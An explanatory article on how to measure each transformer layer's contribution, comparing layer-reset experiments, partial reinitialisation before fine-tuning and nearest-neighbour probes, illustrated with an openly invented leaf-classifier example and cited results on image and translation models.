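# Measuring what each transformer layer contributes: layer resets and nearest-neighbour probes

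## What it can mean for a layer to contribute

A transformer is a neural network that passes its input through a stack of layers. The layers all have the same design, but each has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with stacks of six layers; GPT-3, a large language model, has 96. Researchers need experiments to find out what the fifth or the fiftieth layer does after training, and how well the network would work without it, because they can infer little about either from the shared design.

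Two common experiments each produce a number for every layer that could be called its contribution. In the first, the experimenter replaces one layer's weights in a trained network with untrained ones and records how far performance falls. In the second, the experimenter leaves the network unchanged, collects one layer's output and tests how well a simple classifier can label the inputs from it. The two experiments can lead to completely different conclusions about a layer, because the first measures how much the network relies on that layer's trained weights and the second measures how easily the labels can be recovered from its output.

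### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

A transformer works on a list of vectors, one for each token. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and a learned table turns it into a vector. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer to pictures. Its Vision Transformer cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector with a learned linear map. With patches 16 pixels wide, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The model also adds a class token, which starts as the same learned vector for every picture. After the last layer, its value goes to the classifier.

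A transformer's stack consists of repeated blocks. Each block has an attention sub-layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward sub-layer, which processes each token's vector separately. "Layer" here means a whole block unless a sub-layer is named.

Let x stand for the vectors that enter a block. The attention sub-layer computes something from x, call it a(x), and the block adds it to x. The feed-forward sub-layer then computes m(x + a(x)) from that sum, and the block adds this too. So the whole block turns x into

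x + f(x), where f(x) = a(x) + m(x + a(x)).

In the Vision Transformer, each sub-layer first normalises its input, rescaling the vector to a standard mean and spread, and f includes this step. Vaswani and colleagues instead normalised after each addition, so x + f(x) describes their original design only loosely.

Now number the layers. If x₀ is the embedded input and x₇ the output of layer 7, then x₇ = x₆ + f₇(x₆), and a network of 12 layers ends with

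x₁₂ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + f₁₂(x₁₁).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps what each layer adds unless a later layer removes it.

Although f₇(x₆) is a separate term in the sum, we can't simply read off layer 7's share from it, because the terms depend on one another. Layer 8 takes x₇ as its input, and x₇ contains whatever layer 7 added, so changing f₇ also changes the terms for layers 8 to 12. The size of f₇(x₆) doesn't show how much later layers use it, since they might all rely on a small term or make no use of a large one.

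Plain addition is standard in current language models, but some designs replace or modify it. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed sum with a learned weighting of earlier layers' outputs. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) carries several residual streams side by side and lets each layer mix them, a scheme that *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) adopted for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. To classify inputs from a layer's output in a model with several streams, one must first decide which stream, or which mixture of streams, counts as the output. In their plots, Xie and colleagues also count the attention and feed-forward halves of a block as two layers, so their layer numbers don't match block numbers.

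### Starting weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning

Before training, the software fills each layer with random weights drawn from a chosen distribution. These are the weights at initialisation. Training then adjusts them in many small steps, during which engineers save copies, called checkpoints, of all the weights. Checkpoint 0 is the copy from before the network has seen any data.

Most transformers are trained more than once. Pretraining uses a large general dataset, such as millions of labelled photographs. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset for a specific task. To fine-tune, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace the pretrained network's final classifier, or head, with a single linear layer that has one output for each class of the new task. They then train the old layers and the new head together.

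The alternative is to keep the old layers' weights fixed while the rest of the network trains on a new task. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) call such layers "frozen". A frozen representation is the vector a frozen layer outputs for a given input. Because the weights are fixed, the same picture always gives the same vector, provided the network runs in its test setting, without the random noise that some training methods add. An experimenter can therefore compute the vectors once and store them for analysis.

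A fine-tuned network has two sets of initial weights, the random ones from before pretraining and the pretrained ones from before fine-tuning. Resetting a layer to its "initial values" can mean either. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) reset layers to their pretrained weights because they want to know how far fine-tuning has moved each layer from those weights.

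### One classifier to follow

Our example is a Vision Transformer of the "Base" size, which has 12 blocks and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Each block holds about 7.1 million of the network's 86 million weights (4 × 768² in the attention sub-layer and 2 × 768 × 3,072 in the feed-forward one). These sizes are real, but the task and all the scores that follow are invented.

Suppose a botanist downloads this network pretrained on general photographs, gives it a new head with ten outputs, and fine-tunes the whole network to sort photographs of leaves into ten tree species. The test set has 1,000 photographs, 100 of each species, so guessing would get 10% right. The fine-tuned classifier gets 91%. How much does layer 7 contribute to that accuracy?

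### Does the finished network need this layer's trained weights?

The botanist can replace the weights of layer 7 in the finished classifier with newly drawn random values and rerun the test without further training. The other 11 layers and the head keep their trained weights, and the test photographs stay the same. Accuracy falls from 91% to 45%, so the drop after reset is 46 percentage points.

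Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, introduced this kind of test on image classifiers, most of them convolutional networks, an older design than the Vision Transformer. They defined two kinds of reset. Re-randomisation draws new weights from the distribution that supplied the starting weights, as in the botanist's test. Re-initialisation restores the layer's exact values from checkpoint 0. They called a layer "critical" if resetting it badly damages performance and "ambient" if resetting it barely affects performance. The journal version (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2022) changed "ambient" to "robust".

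The choice of version matters a great deal for the leaf classifier. Suppose the botanist now restores layer 7 to its pretrained weights from the start of fine-tuning, and accuracy is 88%. Layer 7 then looks critical on the first test and close to robust on the second. These results are consistent because the finished network depends on having trained weights in that position, but very little on the changes fine-tuning made to them.

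A reset layer also keeps adding to the residual stream, but its output now comes from untrained weights and feeds into layers 8 to 12. The 46 points therefore measure the combined effect of losing what layer 7 used to add and the harm done by what it adds instead.

### Did the pretrained weights help the network learn the new task?

To answer this question, the botanist has to go back to the pretrained network, before fine-tuning, and make two copies. In one copy, the botanist replaces layer 7's weights with random ones. The botanist then fine-tunes every layer of both copies on the leaf photographs, with the same new head and training settings. The intact copy reaches 91%, as before, and the altered copy reaches 90%.

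Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, called this method partial reinitialization and applied it to BERT, a language model whose base version also has 12 layers. They preferred it to deleting layers because both networks keep the same architecture and capacity and differ only in their starting weights. Yosinski and colleagues had used a similar method on convolutional networks. They copied the first few layers of a trained network, gave all the later ones random weights and trained the result, with the copied layers sometimes frozen.

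The one-point difference reflects how the two networks' starting weights affected learning. By the time of the test, the networks may differ in all 12 layers. Fine-tuning may have restored in layer 7 what was lost when its weights were randomised, or spread the work over neighbouring layers. The network may even have learned to do without the layer, which Tamkin and colleagues point out is possible because of the residual connection. The result can also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data, so they repeated the experiment with 500, 5,000 and, where the task had enough data, 50,000 training examples.

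A one-point difference is also very weak evidence. With 1,000 test photographs and accuracy near 91%, the standard error of a single score is about 0.9 points, and two fine-tuning runs rarely give exactly the same result. The botanist would want several runs of each copy before concluding that the pretrained weights of layer 7 helped at all.

### Can a simple classifier recover the answer from this layer's output?

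The botanist runs a k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) probe on the frozen fine-tuned classifier. Each training photograph passes through the first seven layers, and the botanist stores the class token's vector from layer 7 with the correct species. Each test photograph then goes through the same layers and gets the most common label among the stored vectors closest to its own. At layer 7, the probe classifies 70% of test photographs correctly. It doesn't use layers 8 to 12 or the head.

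Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named such classifiers "probes". They trained one linear classifier on each layer's output without letting the training alter the network. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. In its general form, their question was whether "any information about factor ___" is present at a given point, where the experimenter can fill the blank with any label.

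A probe measures whether a layer's output holds information in a form that a simple classifier can use, not how much information it holds. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so by the data processing inequality it cannot contain more information about the species than the previous layer's output did, and the pixels contain at least as much as any layer. Probe scores can still rise with depth because later layers can put the information into a more usable form. Alain and Bengio explain the difference with a picture of a lion printed as a page of hexadecimal code, in which no one would quickly recognise the lion.

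In a Vision Transformer, the inequality holds for all 197 vectors taken together, but the class token's vector can still gain information, because attention moves information into it from the patches. Before the first block, that vector is identical for every photograph, so a probe on it could do no better than guessing.

The 70% is the probe's score on x₇, the whole residual stream after layer 7, and most of that may have come from earlier layers. If a probe at layer 6 scores 66%, the four-point gain shows only that layer 7 made the species easier for this particular probe to pick out. Layer 7 may also have added things that layer 9 depends on but that don't bring photographs of the same species closer together.

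The botanist must also say which network supplied the vectors. Tamkin and colleagues probed pretrained BERT before any fine-tuning, whereas Matsoukas and colleagues ran their k-NN probes after fine-tuning. A probe on the pretrained network tests what was available before training on the new task. A probe on the fine-tuned network also picks up the changes made by fine-tuning.

### How the answers can come apart

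Suppose the botanist repeats the three experiments for layers 2 and 11, using re-randomisation for every reset. The table gives the invented accuracies, compared with 91% for the full classifier.

| Layer | Reset, then test | Reset, then fine-tune and test | k-NN probe on the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 82% | 31% |
| 7 | 45% | 90% | 70% |
| 11 | 88% | 91% | 90% |

A different layer stands out in each column. The finished classifier depends most on layer 7, but fine-tuning can almost entirely make up for losing that layer's pretrained weights. Layer 2's pretrained weights helped the most. When that layer started with random weights instead, training on the leaf photographs did not bring the network back to 91%. Layer 2 also has the lowest probe score of the three, because a layer can compute features that later layers use without sorting the leaves by species itself. The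 probe does best at layer 11, although the finished network barely needs that layer's trained weights. If the species was already easy to recover from x₁₀, the stream carries that information past layer 11 whatever the layer adds.

"Contribution" could also mean other things. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, object that "layer importance" often conflates what they call necessity and plasticity. Necessity is how much the model's error rises when it skips a layer, so that x passes through unchanged. This is close to what reset-and-test measures, except that reset-and-test gives the layer random weights instead of skipping it. Plasticity is how much fine-tuning changes a layer's weights, which none of the botanist's three experiments measures.

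The right measurement depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to shrink a trained network needs to know how it performs without a layer's trained weights when the other layers aren't retrained. A team deciding which pretrained layers to copy into a new project needs a test that includes fine-tuning. Someone who wants to stop the computation early and classify leaves from a middle layer can use the probe, because the later layers will never run.

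## How to reset a layer and score the result

Layer 7 of the leaf classifier looked critical when the botanist reset it to new random weights and close to robust when the botanist reset it to its pretrained weights. The procedure was otherwise the same, so the choice of replacement weights explains the difference. An experimenter also has to choose how much of the network to reset at once, how to measure the damage, and how small a drop in performance to treat as no drop.

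### The procedure

Zhang and colleagues write θ for a layer's weights, with the layer's number below and the training step above. In a network of 12 layers, θ₇⁰ stands for layer 7's weights before training, θ₇ᵗ for its weights after t steps, and θ₇ᵀ for its weights after the last step, T. Re-initialising layer 7 takes six steps:

1. Draw random starting weights for the whole network and save them as checkpoint 0.
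2. Train the network as usual and save the final weights.
3. Measure the final network's performance on a test set.
4. Replace θ₇ᵀ with θ₇⁰ and leave every other layer alone. The network's weights are now (θ₁ᵀ, …, θ₆ᵀ, θ₇⁰, θ₈ᵀ, …, θ₁₂ᵀ).
5. Measure performance on the same test set, without retraining.
6. Put θ₇ᵀ back and move on to the next layer.

If performance is measured as accuracy, the drop after reset is the result of step 3 minus the result of step 5. To re-randomise the layer, the experimenter changes only step 4, using a fresh random draw instead of θ₇⁰. Training is the only step that takes much compute. After that, resetting each of 12 layers needs 12 more runs through the test set.

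Zhang and colleagues call the result of step 5 the layer's "re-initialization robustness", but they measure performance as test error, so a higher number means a less robust layer. The drop after reset avoids this confusion and makes networks with different full scores easier to compare.

### What to put in place of the trained weights

Restoring the layer's own starting weights is the cleanest test of what training did to that layer, because θ₇⁰ and θ₇ᵀ differ only by the changes training made. Nothing about the replacement is random, so the same checkpoint gives the same result every time. But another training run would begin from different random weights and might end with a different pattern of robust layers, so a claim about an architecture needs several trained networks. Zhang and colleagues used five runs when they compared networks of different widths.

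A fresh draw is usually a harsher test because it erases both what the layer learned and the random weights it started from. The experimenter can and should repeat it with several draws, because results can vary a great deal. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, re-randomised layers in fifty image classifiers and found standard errors of up to 45% for a few layers in some models. They therefore averaged three draws for each layer.

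A fresh draw is often the only option, because many public models come with only their final weights, without checkpoint 0. In principle, the experimenter could recreate the starting weights from the original code and random seed, if the developers published both and the software still behaves the same way. Otherwise, the experimenter has to find out which distribution the developers used and draw from that. The distribution can depend on the layer's type and its numbers of inputs and outputs. Gavrikov and colleagues matched the initialisation of each model's own training method. Someone who fine-tunes a public model already has the starting weights for fine-tuning, because they are the weights that were downloaded.

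Intermediate checkpoints can show when a layer acquired the weights the final network depends on. If the trained network still works with layer 7's weights from epoch 5 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the later changes to that layer were unnecessary. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) used this test on networks that control simulated robot arms. The later layers mostly became robust to resetting within a few epochs, although their weights kept changing. Layers took longer when the training simulations had randomly varied colours and textures.

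Resetting a layer to a later checkpoint can hurt performance more than resetting it to an earlier one. In some of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, many layers did more damage when reset to checkpoint 1 than when reset to checkpoint 0. The researchers suggest that aggressive early learning changes the weights a lot and that later training partly reverses those changes. This fits their measurements on one small image dataset, where some layers were further from their starting weights at checkpoint 1 than at the end of training. On a larger dataset, the relationship was no longer clear.

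The last option is to draw random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Suppose a layer's weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02 and finish with 0.05. A draw from the starting distribution destroys the learned pattern and makes the weights 60% smaller, and either change could cause a drop in performance. A matched draw destroys the pattern but keeps the typical size. If both draws cause the same drop, the change in size probably didn't cause it. But a matched draw keeps the mean and variance that training produced. If a layer is robust to it, this shows only that the network doesn't need the layer's exact pattern of weights. The layer may still have needed training to reach the right scale.

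### Why a layer's own random weights can work when new ones fail

Zhang and colleagues found in a small experiment that resetting a layer to its starting weights and resetting it to fresh random draws do not work equally well, although both sets of weights are equally random and neither contains anything about the training data.

The network has three fully connected layers of 256 units each, in which every unit takes all the previous layer's outputs as inputs, followed by a final layer with one output per class. Zhang and colleagues trained it on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Re-randomising any one layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. When they instead re-initialised one layer at a time, returning it to its starting weights, only the first layer was critical, and the network still worked well after any other layer was reset.

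The likely reason is that training fits the layers to one another. For example, considering only two of its inputs, a unit in the second layer might have weights that start at (0.5, −0.3) and end at (0.6, −0.2). If the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the unit outputs 0.6 with its trained weights and 0.5 with its starting weights, which is close enough for the third layer to use in much the same way. If a fresh draw gives (−0.4, 0.7), the weighted sum is −0.4 and the unit outputs 0, because units in this network turn negative sums into zero. The third layer's weights are still fitted to a unit that responds to the first input, but this unit no longer does. The same kind of mismatch occurs across all 256 units.

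Zhang and colleagues suggest that in a wide enough network the bottom layer can do most of the learning while the layers above act as random projections, which mix their inputs in fixed but arbitrary ways. A random mixture can still leave a 3 distinguishable from an 8, but the layers after it have to fit that particular mixture. This account also explains why the upper layers became more robust as the network got wider. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes that is harder to classify than MNIST, widening had the same effect, but it was weaker.

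How much training changes a layer's weights doesn't seem to explain the layer's robustness. Zhang and colleagues measured the change in two ways, as the root-mean-square change per weight and as the largest change in any single weight, and neither had an obvious relationship with robustness in the MNIST network. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, tried a third measure on a convolutional network: the most that the change in a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. It didn't separate critical from non-critical layers either.

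Distance is sometimes informative. In VGG16, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, the robust upper layers had a smaller root-mean-square change, although the largest single change in those layers was big. The 2022 version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues also reports that many robust layers hardly change during training. But distance is too unreliable to replace the reset, because the effect of a change depends on which weights it alters. If one of a unit's inputs is always zero, that input's weight can move any distance without affecting the output.

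A similar shortcut can mislead in language models. Some researchers compare the vectors that enter and leave a layer, and treat the layer as unimportant if their cosine similarity is high. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) finds that later layers can amplify a small change, and recommends measuring the drop in task accuracy instead.

### How much to reset at once

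Zhang and colleagues use "layer" loosely to mean any part of a network that works as a unit. In VGG networks, each unit is a single convolutional or fully connected layer. On CIFAR10, these networks had critical layers near the input and robust ones near the output, as the MNIST network did, but more of their layers were critical.

ResNets are convolutional networks made of residual blocks, which add their output to their input as transformer blocks do. Zhang and colleagues reset one whole residual block at a time and found that the critical blocks were spread through the network instead of clustered near the input. A ResNet has several stages, and the first block of each stage changes the size of the representation, so it can't pass its input along unchanged. Within each stage, the sensitive blocks were at the beginning, as in a small VGG network.

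The other blocks were often robust to re-initialisation. The robust blocks could also be given new random weights with little loss of accuracy, unlike any layer of the MNIST network. This may be because the input carried past a block is much larger than what the block adds. Spare capacity also seems to matter. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, many blocks of the small ResNet18 were sensitive even though their counterparts in larger ResNets were not.

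Resetting a smaller unit locates the damage more precisely. Chatterji and colleagues separately reset each convolution in a ResNet18 to its starting weights. Most of these resets had little effect on training error, but one convolution in the second stage was critical. Gavrikov and colleagues also reset single convolutions, but left the neighbouring normalisation layers unchanged so that the reset wouldn't disturb the scale of the signal.

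Their results also show how much a layer's score depends on training. All fifty of their models were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, but by different methods. No layer was robust in all of them. One convolution in the third stage had an average criticality of 36% on a scale from 0% to 100%, but reached 95% in a model trained with PixMix, which alters the training pictures. The first convolution and the final classifier were critical in every model. Finding that a layer is robust in one trained network is therefore weak evidence that the same layer will be robust in another, even one with the same design.

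In a transformer, the natural units to reset are the block and its two sub-layers. Resetting the whole block measures how much the network relies on training at that depth. If it relies on it heavily, separate resets of the attention and feed-forward sub-layers can show where the reliance lies. In the leaf classifier, the feed-forward sub-layer has two-thirds of each block's weights, so a larger drop from resetting it partly reflects the larger number of weights reset.

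The separate drops needn't add up to the drop for the whole block. Nor do the drops for single blocks need to add up to the drop for several, as Zhang and colleagues found when they reset several layers together. In a wide network with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST, every layer above the first was robust when reset alone, but the network failed when they returned all of those layers to their starting weights at once. It did much better when they reset every other layer, so that each reset layer had trained neighbours. About half the layers could then be jointly robust.

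They found the same in deep ResNets on CIFAR10. The largest, ResNet152, has 50 residual blocks in four stages. Resetting all but the first block of each stage, 46 blocks in total, lowered its accuracy substantially, although most of those blocks could be reset one at a time with little effect. Again, resetting every other block did less harm. So if resetting each of ten layers alone lowers accuracy by half a point, an engineer can't assume that resetting all ten together will lower it by five points.

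Another way to test a group of layers is to train the network without ever training them. Zhang and colleagues compared this with single resets. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, they obtained these test errors:

| Treatment | Test error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Train the full network | 34.74% | |
| Reset one layer after training (average over layers) | 38.54% | 3.80 points |
| Freeze a group of layers at their starting weights, then train the rest | 44.36% | 9.62 points |
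| Remove the group, then train the rest | 41.50% | 6.76 points |

In the second row, the other layers trained alongside a working layer that was reset only afterwards. In the third and fourth rows, they could adapt from the start of training, and the network still did worse. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the second changes one layer at a time and the last two change a whole group. Still, a small average drop after single resets clearly doesn't mean that the network would have done as well with all those layers untrained. The average may also hide a few layers with much larger drops.

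The last two rows are harder to explain. On CIFAR10, networks did about as well with the chosen layers removed as with them frozen. Zhang and colleagues write that removing the layers leaves a significant gap on ImageNet, and infer that the frozen layers' random projections help maintain accuracy. But ResNet50 made fewer errors with the layers removed than with them frozen, so in that network the untrained layers seem to have reduced accuracy.

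These networks also performed worse than the architecture can. The researchers left out batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, and weight decay, which keeps weights small, because both affect how weights change during training. With both in place, ResNet50's error on ImageNet was 25.0%. Differences between layers were still pronounced with both in place, but the figures in the table come from networks trained without them.

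### How to measure the damage

Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it measures only how often the top answer is right. A reset that makes the leaf classifier much less confident may leave accuracy unchanged. Test loss would show the change because it depends on the probability given to the correct answer. On a fully connected MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with either measure. Chatterji and colleagues saw similar trends in training loss, training error and test error when they reset parts of a ResNet18.

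Gavrikov and colleagues compare the network's output probabilities before and after the reset using cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose that for a picture of a leaf, the full network gives probabilities of 0.9 for oak and 0.1 for beech, and the reset network gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both rank oak first, so accuracy doesn't change, but the cosine distance is about 0.11. They average this distance over 10,000 ImageNet pictures to measure criticality.

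This measure needs no labels, and it detects when a reset network makes different mistakes at the same overall rate. But it counts any change as damage, so the distance goes up whether a reset corrects some of the network's errors or introduces new ones. A study of how well the network does its job should therefore report accuracy as well.

Other tasks need different measures. Dai and colleagues counted how often the robot arm reached its target within 20 time steps, over a fixed grid of 80 or 250 targets. Sometimes the examples also need to be split into groups, because a single overall accuracy can't show how a reset affects each group. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) describes experiments on networks trained with some wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. The researchers reset each layer to earlier checkpoints and scored the correctly and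 incorrectly labelled examples separately. Resetting the final layers had little effect on the memorised examples, which is evidence against the idea that networks store them there. The layers critical for memorised examples were similar to those critical for correctly labelled ones.

Zhang and colleagues call a layer robust if resetting it causes "no or negligible decrease in performance", so the experimenter then has to decide which drops are negligible. In practice, the threshold has to depend on the purpose and the size of the test set. A one-point drop that may not matter in a study of how networks work could matter a great deal in a medical system.

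The test set limits how small a drop one can detect. Suppose the botanist resets a layer and 30 of the 1,000 photographs change from right to wrong, while 10 change from wrong to right, for a drop of 2 points. Because the same photographs appear in both tests, only the 40 that changed contribute to the uncertainty, and the standard error is about √40 / 1,000, or 0.6 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different photographs would give a standard error of about 1.3 points and make the same drop look like noise. With either calculation, a threshold of 0.2 points would be too small for this test set. It is best to set the threshold before looking at the results, and to publish every layer's drop along with the labels "robust" and "critical", so that readers can apply their own threshold.

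### A graded score

A full reset tests only one alternative to the trained weights. Two layers may both fail when reset to their initial weights, even though one would work if moved 10% of the way from its initial to its trained weights and the other would need to move 90%. Chatterji and colleagues designed a criticality score that captures this difference.

They draw a straight line from a layer's starting weights to its final ones. For layer 7, the points on the line are

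θ₇(α) = (1 − α)θ₇⁰ + αθ₇ᵀ,

where α = 0 gives the starting weights and α = 1 the trained weights. At each point they also add random noise with standard deviation σ to the weights, to see how precisely the layer has to be set. They then look for the values of α and σ, both between 0 and 1, that give the smallest value of

α² ‖θ₇ᵀ − θ₇⁰‖² / σ²,

on condition that the network's average training error stays at or below a chosen limit ε. All other layers keep their trained weights. The distance ‖θ₇ᵀ − θ₇⁰‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the layer's weights. In their experiments the limit was 0.1, or 10% of training examples wrong.

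The formula divides the distance a layer must keep from its starting weights by the amount of noise it can tolerate at that point, then squares the result. A layer gets a low score if its weights can move most of the way back to their starting values and don't need to be exact.

Here is an invented example. Layer A has moved a distance of 10 during training. The experimenter tries three points on the line and finds the most noise that keeps training error within the limit at each:

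| α | Distance from start | Most noise allowed (σ) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | (10 / 0.05)² = 40,000 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.04 | (5 / 0.04)² = 15,625 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.01 | (2 / 0.01)² = 40,000 |

The middle point gives the lowest of these values, so layer A's criticality score is 15,625. Going further back shortens the distance, but the layer then tolerates so little noise that the score rises again. Layer B has also moved a distance of 10, but it still works at α = 0.1 with noise of 0.05, so its score is at most (1 / 0.05)² = 400. Both layers might fail a full reset, but layer B depends much less on its training. If a layer works at α = 0 with some noise added, its score is zero.

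Chatterji and colleagues developed the score to explain why some architectures do better than others on new data. They added up the layer scores in each of nine networks trained on CIFAR10 and ranked the networks by the total. In 28 of the 36 pairs, the network with the lower total also had the smaller gap between test and training error. None of the other measures they tried, including the number of weights and the total distance moved, matched the order of the gaps as well. Nine networks are a small sample, though, and the two fully connected ones were so much worse than the rest that they accounted for 14 of the 28 correct pairs.

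The score takes far more computation than a reset, since each layer needs a search over many combinations of α and σ. It also depends on what counts as a small amount of noise, because noise of 0.01 is minor for a layer whose weights are around 1 but overwhelming for one whose weights are around 0.001. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, therefore scaled the noise to the size of each layer's weights. They moved layers back both along the straight line and along the path that training had taken, using saved checkpoints. They found that both paths gave useful results, and that the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy was a better starting point than the final one.

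### What a robust layer did not need

How to interpret a robust layer depends on where its starting weights came from. If they were random, the finished network doesn't need the changes training made to that layer, provided the other layers keep their trained weights. The network may still need the layer itself. In the MNIST network, for example, the second layer works with its starting weights but fails with new random ones, so the layers above it use its output.

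Dai and colleagues separated these two ideas in experiments with robot arms. Their networks had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one time step to the next in a hidden state. In nearly all the networks, this layer was quite robust to re-initialisation. The researchers then held the hidden state constant at its average value so that it could no longer carry information. In a network trained for one of the two arms, with varied colours and textures and without direct readings of the joint positions, the success rate fell from 98.3% to 65.8%. This network needed the memory the recurrent layer provided, even though the layer didn't need training in most of the networks.

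If the starting weights were pretrained, a robust layer is one that fine-tuning didn't need to change. The layer may still have needed pretraining. Restoring layer 7 of the leaf classifier to its pretrained weights lowered the score by only 3 points, because the layer could already do nearly all of its work before fine-tuning on the botanist's collection. That work is essential, so an engineer who removed the layer because the drop was small might ruin the classifier.

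The interpretation of a critical layer also depends on which weights it was reset to. If the model fails when the layer returns to its random starting weights, the model relied on that layer's training. If it fails when the layer returns to its pretrained weights, the layer had to change for the new task, or at least had to change because the layers around it did.

Neyshabur and colleagues reset layers in two sets of networks, one trained on chest X-rays from random weights and the other fine-tuned on chest X-rays after learning to classify ImageNet photographs. The pattern of robust and critical layers was similar in both, except that the final classification layer was critical only in the fine-tuned networks. They call this expected but don't say why. A plausible reason is that the pretrained layers already produce useful features and change little during fine-tuning, so the final layer,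 which starts from random weights, has to adapt to them. In a network trained from scratch, the earlier layers can adapt to the final layer's random starting weights.

The similar patterns in the other layers mean different things in the two sets of networks. A robust layer in the networks trained from scratch still worked when reset to untrained weights, while one in the fine-tuned networks was reset to weights already trained on all of ImageNet. Anyone publishing reset results should therefore state which checkpoint the replacement weights came from and whether the network had already been trained at that point.

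## What resets have shown in transformers for translation, speech, images and text

The 2019 reset experiments on image classifiers included no transformers. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues, in the 2022 journal version, also found robust and critical layers in a transformer language model, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers. The language model was trained on LM1B, a benchmark of about a billion words. MLP-Mixers are image networks that use feed-forward layers instead of attention to move information between patches.

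In the transformers that other researchers have tested, resetting a single layer rarely reduces the network to guessing and usually lowers performance much less. But the location of the sensitive layers in the stack differs between studies.

### Translation relies most on the layers nearest the input and output

Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, tested the original transformer design, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation one token at a time. In their standard model, the encoder and decoder have six layers each. An encoder layer has two sub-layers, attention and feed-forward. A decoder layer has three: self-attention to the words already written, encoder-attention to the encoder's output, and feed-forward. They tested each of the 30 sub-layers separately, in models trained on 4.6 million English-German or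 35.5 million English-French sentence pairs. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones.

Wang and Tu gave each sub-layer two scores. For the contribution score, they replaced the sub-layer's output with zeros and measured the fall in BLEU. They capped the fall at 10% of the full model's score and divided it by the largest fall among the sub-layers. The English-German model scored 27.56, so the cap was about 2.8 points. A sub-layer whose removal lowered BLEU by 3 points therefore got the same score as one whose removal ruined the translation.

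Their criticality score simplifies Chatterji and colleagues' score. It is the smallest α, the fraction of the way from the starting weights to the trained ones, at which the model stays within 0.5 BLEU of its full performance. Unlike the original, it does not account for how far the weights moved in training or how much noise they tolerate.

The two scores mostly agreed. Decoder self-attention was the least important type of sub-layer and decoder feed-forward the most important. Lower layers mattered more in the encoder, while in the decoder the upper encoder-attention and feed-forward sub-layers mattered more than those below them. The model unsurprisingly needs some encoder-attention, since it is the decoder's only access to the source sentence. Wang and Tu relate the greater importance of the upper encoder-attention sub-layers to earlier work suggesting that the lower part of the decoder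 behaves more like a language model, which predicts the next word from the words before it.

The two measures differed most for the feed-forward sub-layers at the bottom of the decoder. Removing them did a lot of damage, but their criticality scores were low. Wang and Tu explain that the model translated badly when these weights were at or very near their starting values, but well once they had moved a short way towards their trained values. A full reset would have made these sub-layers look as critical as any other, although most of their change during training was unnecessary.

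The pattern held for three random seeds, for a model with 12 layers and for one with vectors twice as wide. The number of unimportant sub-layers, however, depended on how the model was trained. Wang and Tu varied dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. More dropout generally produced more unimportant sub-layers:

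| Dropout rate | BLEU, English-German |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.58 |
| 0.1 | 27.56 |
| 0.3 | 27.43 |
| 0.5 | 25.72 |

The models with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3 translated about equally well, but fewer sub-layers were important in the model with more dropout. When Wang and Tu increased the training data from 5 million to 20 million English-French sentence pairs, more sub-layers became important and BLEU rose from 39.67 to 40.71. The lowest encoder self-attention, the lowest decoder feed-forward and the highest encoder-attention sub-layers were important in all of these models.

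Wang and Tu tested whether the unimportant sub-layers had simply trained badly by measuring how well each sub-layer passes on the error signals that drive training, where 1 is ideal. For most types of sub-layer, this value hardly changed with depth, so it could not explain why importance did. But for English-German decoder self-attention, it fell from 0.93 in the bottom layer to 0.15 in the top one, which Wang and Tu attribute to the masking that hides later tokens from the decoder. Their argument against poor training is therefore weakest for decoder self-attention, the least important type of sub-layer. They also found that most of the important sub-layers stood out by the third or fourth epoch, but not at initialisation.

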